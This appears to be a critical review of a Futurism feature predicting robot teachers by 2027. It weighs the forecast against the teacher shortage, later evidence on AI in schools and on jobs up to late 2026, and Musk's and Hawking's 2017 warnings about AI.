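Seldon was also talking about software on screens, which would listen to a pupil's voice, read the pupil's face and adjust the lesson, so that children could learn at their own pace instead of in year groups. Houser says that "robots" can mean either programs or humanoid machines, but not which kind Seldon meant. This ambiguity confuses the end of the feature, where Terry Heick, who runs the education publisher TeachThought, calls it far-fetched that Johnny 5, the robot from the film *Short Circuit*, could be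 teaching a class within a decade. His objection is a good one, but it doesn't address what Seldon forecast.

Houser also left out Seldon's reservations. He warned that the technology could "infantilise" pupils and teachers, and that people might lose the satisfaction they get from work. A sentence on these worries and another on the overseers would have made the forecast more believable and helped readers see how to test it.

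### The shortage of teachers

The feature then covers the shortage of teachers. The United Nations wants every child to have a good education by 2030. UNESCO estimated that this would take 68.7 million new primary and secondary teachers, 20.1 million to expand the workforce and 48.6 million to replace those who leave. In 2014, roughly 9% of children aged 5 to 11 and 16% of those aged 12 to 14 were not in school.

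Houser understands the appeal of robot teachers, but facts she reports count against the idea. More than 70% of the children out of school live in Southern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and most schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack electricity or drinking water. A school without power can't run a digital teacher. The timing is also a problem, because Rose Luckin, a professor at University College London, told Futurism that robots would not match human teachers for at least the next decade. That leaves about three years before the UN's deadline.

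The schools with the worst shortages might also gain the least from the technology. In the Ryan Institute on Complexity's podcast *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All* (2026), Justin Reich, an education researcher at MIT, looked back over a century of classroom inventions. He found that the gains are usually modest and tend to go to affluent schools.

Houser also counts it as an advantage that digital teachers would need no pay or days off and would never be late, and that administrators could send a new curriculum to a whole "fleet" of them at once. An article published by BERA, the British Educational Research Association, linked enthusiasm for robot teachers to a political view of human ones as costly and stubborn. Houser writes that the job demands "nearly superhuman" empathy, but her list treats teachers mainly as an expense. It also leaves out what schools would pay for licences,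 repairs and replacements.

Houser lists as an advantage that the systems "would never make mistakes", but she gives no source and later contradicts the claim by mentioning the need for oversight when AI systems "do encounter problems". Software that judges a child's understanding from a few answers or a facial expression has to guess, and some guesses will be wrong.

She also writes that digital teachers, "if programmed correctly", would show no bias over gender, race or class. If "correctly" means "without bias", the statement is true of any system and doesn't show whether anyone can build one. A system with correct code can also pick up prejudice from its training data. People knew this by July 2017, when the AI researcher Toby Walsh listed biased algorithms among the things governments should already be regulating, in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's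 Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. Houser and Galeon raised the problem themselves in the Google article.

### What the interviews add

Luckin makes the feature's strongest argument against Seldon. She doubts that any robot will ever do everything a teacher does in a day, partly because teachers rely on social interaction to work out what their pupils need. She proposes giving each teacher an AI assistant to take attendance, do routine grading and search online for suitable lesson plans. She predicted that every teacher could have one within a decade. Some pupils would also work with tutoring software while the teacher helped others.

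Houser tries to defend the original forecast by pointing out that few studies have compared human and robot teachers directly. The shortage of studies makes the size of the gap between them uncertain, but it is no reason to expect robots to close it.

Luckin's proposal is also more ambitious than it sounds. Classrooms could have eye-tracking, gesture recognition and physiological sensors, and teachers could learn which children had slept badly, eaten poorly or were under stress. Much of this is Seldon's face-reading software under a teacher's control. Jacobs found the idea of analysing pupils' stress "just a tad creepy". Luckin did warn about the misuse of data, but Houser then remarks that data protection will be a concern everywhere, not only in schools. That is true, but children can't easily opt out of school the way adults can often opt out of using a product.

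One of Houser's examples shows how such a system could mislead. A student might learn that she gets lower marks on days she takes public transport instead of walking, and change her habits. But perhaps she takes the bus when she is late or tired, in which case walking wouldn't help.

According to Heick, talk of a "symbolically mindless robot" taking over their job could make teachers feel that others consider their skills easy to copy. He himself thought teaching is so hard that anything that makes it easier has value. Houser agrees with Luckin that developers should involve teachers, parents and students, and adds that the process will probably take "decades at best", which makes the 2027 date unlikely.

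Houser's later item, "China's AI Teachers Could Revolutionize Education Worldwide", summarises one *MIT Technology Review* story in about 230 words. Houser writes that tax breaks, competitive families and plentiful data had helped AI spread in Chinese education, where tens of millions of students were using it. The item mentions weak privacy protection only as an advantage for developers and raises no objection to systems that monitor classrooms. Houser sensibly says the technology's future depends on whether it produces lasting benefits, but gives no evidence on whether students had learned more so far.

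The feature includes an expert who disagrees with the forecast, an alternative to it and some idea of why teachers might resist. Houser still quotes no working teacher, and nothing suggests that anyone asked Seldon to respond to Luckin.

### Seldon's forecast in late 2026

Seldon still stood by his prediction in March 2018, according to Next Nature (2018). As of December 2026, the prediction has about nine months left to come true, and it almost certainly won't as Houser reported it.

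A few schools resemble what Seldon described. *An Army of Robot Teachers*, a critical newsletter from The Education Report, quotes the journalist Katya Schwenk on schools that use 2 Hour Learning, a product billed as an "AI tutor" that can replace all classroom teachers. Children there spend two hours a day on educational apps and the afternoon on other activities. Two hours is about 30% of a normal school day, the share Seldon expected pupils to spend in class. Humanoid robots are rarer. TN Ed Report's *More About Robot Teachers* describes a small district in western New York that was about to become one of the first in the country to put one in a classroom.

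Luckin's forecast of assistants has proved more accurate, though not every teacher has one. In December 2025, Thomas Hatch visited a leading primary school in Suzhou, China, where teachers described the different ways they were using AI and the questions it raised for them. His account, *Can AI Ignite the Mind and Heart* (2026), shows teachers using AI as a tool rather than being replaced by it. American teachers had shown an interest in this kind of help years earlier. In a survey reported in Education Week's *Teachers, the Robots Are Coming* (2020), the most common answer, chosen by 44%, was that robots could best take over administrative tasks such as taking attendance and making copies.

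Seldon was probably wrong to think that instruction could be separated from the rest of a teacher's job. The National Education Policy Center's *Claims That ‘AI Can Replace Teachers’ Betray a Very Poor Understanding of Teachers’ Work* attributes such forecasts to people who know little about the professions. That can't be the whole explanation, since Seldon had run a school. But the article's main point, that such work takes emotional skill, improvisation and knowledge that is hard to put into words, is close to Luckin's.

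In September 2026 the two largest US school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026). Because the bans apply to students, they are a bigger obstacle to Seldon's automated tutor than to Luckin's assistant for teachers.

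Houser had predicted that persuading people would be "the real challenge", and Luckin told her that developing the technology would be the simple part. The bans support Houser's prediction, but Luckin's remark looks too optimistic. Education Week reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026) that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies, about 3%, that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Software can now talk about any school subject, but getting children to learn more from it is harder than building it, and a parent who doubts it is not necessarily prejudiced against technology.

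### Millions of lost jobs

Early in the feature, Houser writes that research suggests technology will automate a huge share of the world's jobs, "leaving millions unemployed". She names no study and gives no date, so the claim is hard to test. She also says experts disagree about which jobs are at risk.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. But Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) reported that the gap came from employers not hiring rather than from layoffs, and that AI was only a possible cause. The rest of the US economy had added 4.4 million jobs since April 2023.

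Young people may be the most affected. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

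Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests something else was at least partly responsible. In May 2025, Fortune reported on a study of AI chatbots in 7,000 workplaces that found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. These studies make it plausible that AI is closing some routes into work for young people, but they don't show the mass unemployment that Houser's sentence suggests.

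Houser's colleagues did most of Futurism's reporting on automation. One page of the site's coverage of job displacement lists 14 stories, nine by Dom Galeon and none by Houser.

### What Musk and Hawking said

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, spoke to US governors in Rhode Island on 15 July 2017. When Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs, Musk replied that "robots will do everything better than us", KPBS (2017) reported. But he was more worried about what he called a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". He argued that governments usually regulate an industry only after a series of disasters and a public outcry, which would be too late with AI. He cited his own access to the most advanced AI as a reason for concern, according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, though his listeners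 couldn't check this.

The physicist Stephen Hawking warned about AI several times that year. In March he told *The Times* that controlling AI would need "some form of world government". In the autumn he told *WIRED* that he feared AI might "replace humans altogether". He reasoned that people already design computer viruses, so someone will eventually design an AI that improves and copies itself. He was less certain at the Web Summit in Lisbon on 6 November, where he said that success in creating AI could be the best or worst event in the history of civilisation and that "we just don't know" which, as Detrick (2017) reported in *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All*. He also spoke of nearer dangers, including autonomous weapons and "new ways for the few to oppress the many", according to The Week's *Stephen Hawking*.

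Houser could easily have found rebuttals. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told Discover that Musk's obsession distracted people from AI's effects on jobs and weapons, and he opposed a new regulator. Walsh called Musk alarmist, because most of the 300 researchers he had surveyed expected human-level AI to take at least 50 years. But he agreed that regulation of the flawed systems already in use should start at once. The writer Martin Ford considered Musk's fears legitimate but probably at least 30 to 50 years early. AI's progress since then makes those timelines look long, but it doesn't by itself prove Musk right about the danger.

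None of this is in the feature. Houser mentions Musk and Hawking once, in a passage about why people might resist AI in schools. She writes that some may be "biased against the technology" because they fear unemployment, and that others may struggle to forget the two men's "doomsday scenarios." She doesn't explain the scenarios or say whether they are plausible. Leaving them aside was reasonable, since they have little to do with software that takes attendance, but she presents them as an attitude for developers to overcome instead of an argument to answer. "Biased" is also an odd word for teachers who fear for their jobs, since the article begins by announcing that they will be replaced.

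No traceable report on either man's warnings carries Houser's byline. Galeon's *Stephen Hawking warns AI could replace humanity* (2017) covered the *WIRED* interview for Futurism. He mentioned that many experts considered such warnings fear-mongering, but named none. Futurism's page on AI ethics lists Christianna Reedy's story about Musk repeating his concerns on a Tesla earnings call. Nothing links Houser to *Elon Musk*, Futurism's report on the governors' meeting.

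Houser's one story on the ethics page, "Professor: Lawmakers Must Treat Google Like A 'World Power'", is about a member of Google's short-lived AI ethics board who wanted lawmakers to rethink how they regulate the company. The danger in that story is corporate power rather than a machine that escapes human control.
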